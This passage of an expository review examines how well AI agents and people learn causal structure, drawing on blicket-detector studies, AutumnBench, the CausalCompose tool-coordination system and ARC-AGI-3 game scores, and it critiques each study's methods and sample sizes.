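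summed over the two types of floor. Agent A goes left on one floor and right on the other wherever the pill is, so the average is about a half.

Other examples use the same method. One agent had to remember a cue from the start of a corridor, and seemed to do so without internal memory. It kept track of the cue by walking along one wall or the other. When the analyst pushed it to the opposite wall, it reached the correct end in at most 11% of runs, while an agent with internal memory still did so in 99.6%. In another example, two agents always step sideways together, and one is copying the other. Observation alone gives each a 50% chance of being the leader. If the analyst pushes the red agent left and the blue one goes right, the probability that blue is the leader rises to 82%.

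The causal model in this method is the analyst's model of what drives the agent's behaviour. Agent B's success shows that it responds to the pill's position and not to the floor, but an agent following a simple rule to head towards pills would also succeed. The method is better at detecting when an agent passes a test for the wrong reason than at showing that an agent has a causal model.

### Finding which objects switch on a machine

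Language models can take tests that psychologists designed for children, such as the blicket-detector task. In this task, a machine switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets and whether any one of them is enough or all of them must be present. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 306 adults and six language models with four objects, two of which were blickets. One group of adults and all the models could test any combination and stop when they were ready.

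| Found both the objects and the rule | Any one is enough | All must be present |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 46% | 4% |

GPT-5, which is well behind current models, did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally remained below the "top" humans on the harder rule, but they define top humans as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. The 24 trials per rule were six arrangements repeated four times, at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so the models' results are somewhat less certain than the number of trials suggests.

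The task doesn't need much searching. Testing each object alone, then each set of three, takes eight tests and always settles the answer when two objects work. If any one is enough, exactly two single objects will switch the machine on. If both are needed, no single object will, and the machine will stay off exactly when one of the two is missing. On the harder rule, adults who succeeded used about 11 tests and GPT-5 used about 10, so neither was especially efficient. (Children in a virtual version made about 12 actions under either rule, according to *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022).)

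People did better when they chose the tests themselves. Under the harder rule, 69% of those who chose found the right objects, compared with 45% of a second group, who each watched the tests and results of someone in the first group and so had the same evidence. A third group proposed tests but received the results of another person's tests, and only 12% found the objects. Samiei and colleagues take this to mean that learners need to see the outcomes of their own interventions, but the mismatched results may also just have confused the third group.

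These two rules are now too easy for some language-model agents. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses them only as a baseline for harder ones, because every agent identified them correctly in every run. Both rules are also familiar, and the learner is given them as answer options. A perfect score therefore shows that a model can choose useful interventions and combine the results, but not that it could come up with an unfamiliar kind of causal rule.

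### Exploring before the question is known

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, introduced AutumnBench, which tests a broader kind of knowledge. It has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and games of strategy. The learner first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no reward and the option to reset it. It knows what type of question is coming but not the question itself. There are three types:

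- **Masked frames.** The learner watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the correct ending from six options.
- **Change detection.** One of the world's rules changes during a new session, and the learner has to say when.
- **Planning.** The learner has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement, without resetting.

The second type resembles a revaluation test with changed routes, except that the learner has to notice the change on its own. A learner that stored only long-run totals would have difficulty, because it would need to predict the next step to recognise that something else had happened.

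Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People did better on every type of question. But the human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so humans get full credit for an all-or-nothing problem if only five of the 20 people solved it. Each model had one attempt. The models also date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

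The records of how people and models explored are more informative. People used about an eighth of their actions to reset the world and another eighth to wait and watch. No model used more than 7% of its actions on the two combined, and Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had done before. A controlled experiment would work the same way, since returning to the same starting point and changing one action isolates that action's effect. Warrier and colleagues suggest this explanation but point out that they have shown only a correlation between resets and better scores.

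The models also had trouble updating the rules they had inferred. Some detected that observations in the test contradicted those rules but still used them to answer.

### Giving an agent the causal graph

If language-model agents lack causal knowledge, one could supply it. Song and Cai tried this in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2027, released October 2026) with agents that coordinate several connected tools, such as a shop's payment and delivery systems.

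Suppose an agent learns from records in which a hidden factor influences both which actions appear and what happens next, as in the caretaker's problem. Let γ be the strength of the factor's effect on the outcome, and m the difference in the factor's average between observing an action and imposing it. For a linear model, a theorem shows that even the best possible predictor trained on the records has a squared error of at least γ²m² when the agent acts for itself, however many records it has. In a simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 increased this predictor's total error from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal graph stayed at 0.040.

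Song and Cai's system, CausalCompose, looks for links between tools by checking whether a change in one is repeatedly followed by a response in another. It then uses these links to check the agent's proposed actions before carrying them out. They tested it on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on customer service for a shop and an airline (τ-bench).

| Tasks completed | Household | Shop | Airline |
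|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Model of which events follow which | 37% | 33% | 33% |
| True causal graph supplied | 43% | 52% | 24% |
| CausalCompose | 50% | 55% | 39% |

The true graph helped in the shop but hardly at all in the household tasks, and on airline tasks it did worse than the sequence model. In a separate test on τ-bench, highlighting the current goal raised success with the same true graph from 45% to 75%. An agent can therefore be given a correct causal graph and not use it.

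It is less clear that causal knowledge explains CausalCompose's advantage. The system also checks prerequisites and feeds back the result of each action, which could help even with a rough list of what usually comes first. The prompt's wording mattered too, since leaving out one part of it in a related version cut success on airline tasks from 39% to 28%. The samples also seem small. Many of the τ-bench percentages are multiples of 1/21, which suggests that some conditions had only 21 runs, so the gap between 52% and 38% could come from three tasks.

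Another weakness is that the procedure for finding links accepts a link after a single successful check. The accompanying theorem guarantees only that the procedure will eventually find all the true links, and does not limit how many false ones it accepts.

### Unfamiliar games

Yiu and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that large language models have "very limited causal inference and learning capacities", citing studies from 2021 to 2024. They say this is because the models pick up patterns in text and pictures produced by people, who do have causal models.

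This is out of date as a general statement about what models can do. GPT-5's results on the machine count against it, and two of the researchers behind that study, Yiu and Gopnik, also wrote the earlier paper. But AI systems still do worse than people at learning by acting, and the strongest evidence for this comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of turn-based games by the ARC Prize Foundation. The games have no instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random does badly. People can solve all the games, but the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

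By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

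To get such scores, a system must quickly learn the effects of its own actions in a game it hasn't seen before, which it can't do by recalling which events usually go together in text. The scores are good evidence that these systems can build a usable transition model during a game. Astra wrote some of its model down in compact notes, which recorded the lengths of moving parts and what each control did, according to a description by ARC Prize quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the system impressive but said nobody yet knew how robust this ability was.

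A high score reflects both the model and its harness, the program that connects it to the game. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The standard harness already lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. A low score may therefore reflect poor record-keeping rather than an inability to learn causes.

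*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that writes a program to predict how a game will respond, plans with that program, and chooses actions likely to expose mistakes in it. On 25 games the agent scored 84.3, compared with 63.7 for a simpler agent built on the same language model, GPT-5.5. It led by 38.9 to 28.2 after two hours of play, and the gap grew with more time.

A program like this can be more than a transition model if it updates each object by a separate rule, because someone can then delete one rule, set that object by hand and run the rest, as the truncated factorisation formula does with a causal network. But the game tests only predictions about moves the player can make. Two programs can make the same predictions for all of those moves, and so get the same score, yet differ in which object drives which, as could happen with the red and green lights that come on together at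 the press of a button.

Success at the games also doesn't show whether a system can cope with confounded records. A player chooses its own moves based on what it has seen, so they aren't confounded as the caretaker's were. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) recommends testing world models with actions held out of training and with direct interventions on objects. An overall game score doesn't separate the abilities these tests measure from planning or working out the goal.

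The games are also designed to draw on basic ideas about how the world works that people bring to any new situation, though they use no language or specialist knowledge. A system with the same ideas has far fewer explanations to consider than one that starts from nothing. People have this advantage too, so it is no reason to dismiss the scores, but the scores don't show how well the systems would do in a world where those ideas were misleading.

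*ExplorationBench* (2026) tries to separate the abilities to design experiments, interpret them and apply known rules. A model investigates a world with deliberately unfamiliar rules by submitting probes, and then, in 69 of the 70 tasks, must write a program that gives the correct output on every test input. In one condition the model chooses the probes, in another it receives probes someone else chose, with their results and in the same format, and in a third it receives the complete rules. If a model fails even with the complete rules, it has difficulty applying them. If it succeeds with someone else's probes but not with its own, it can interpret experiments but designs them poorly.
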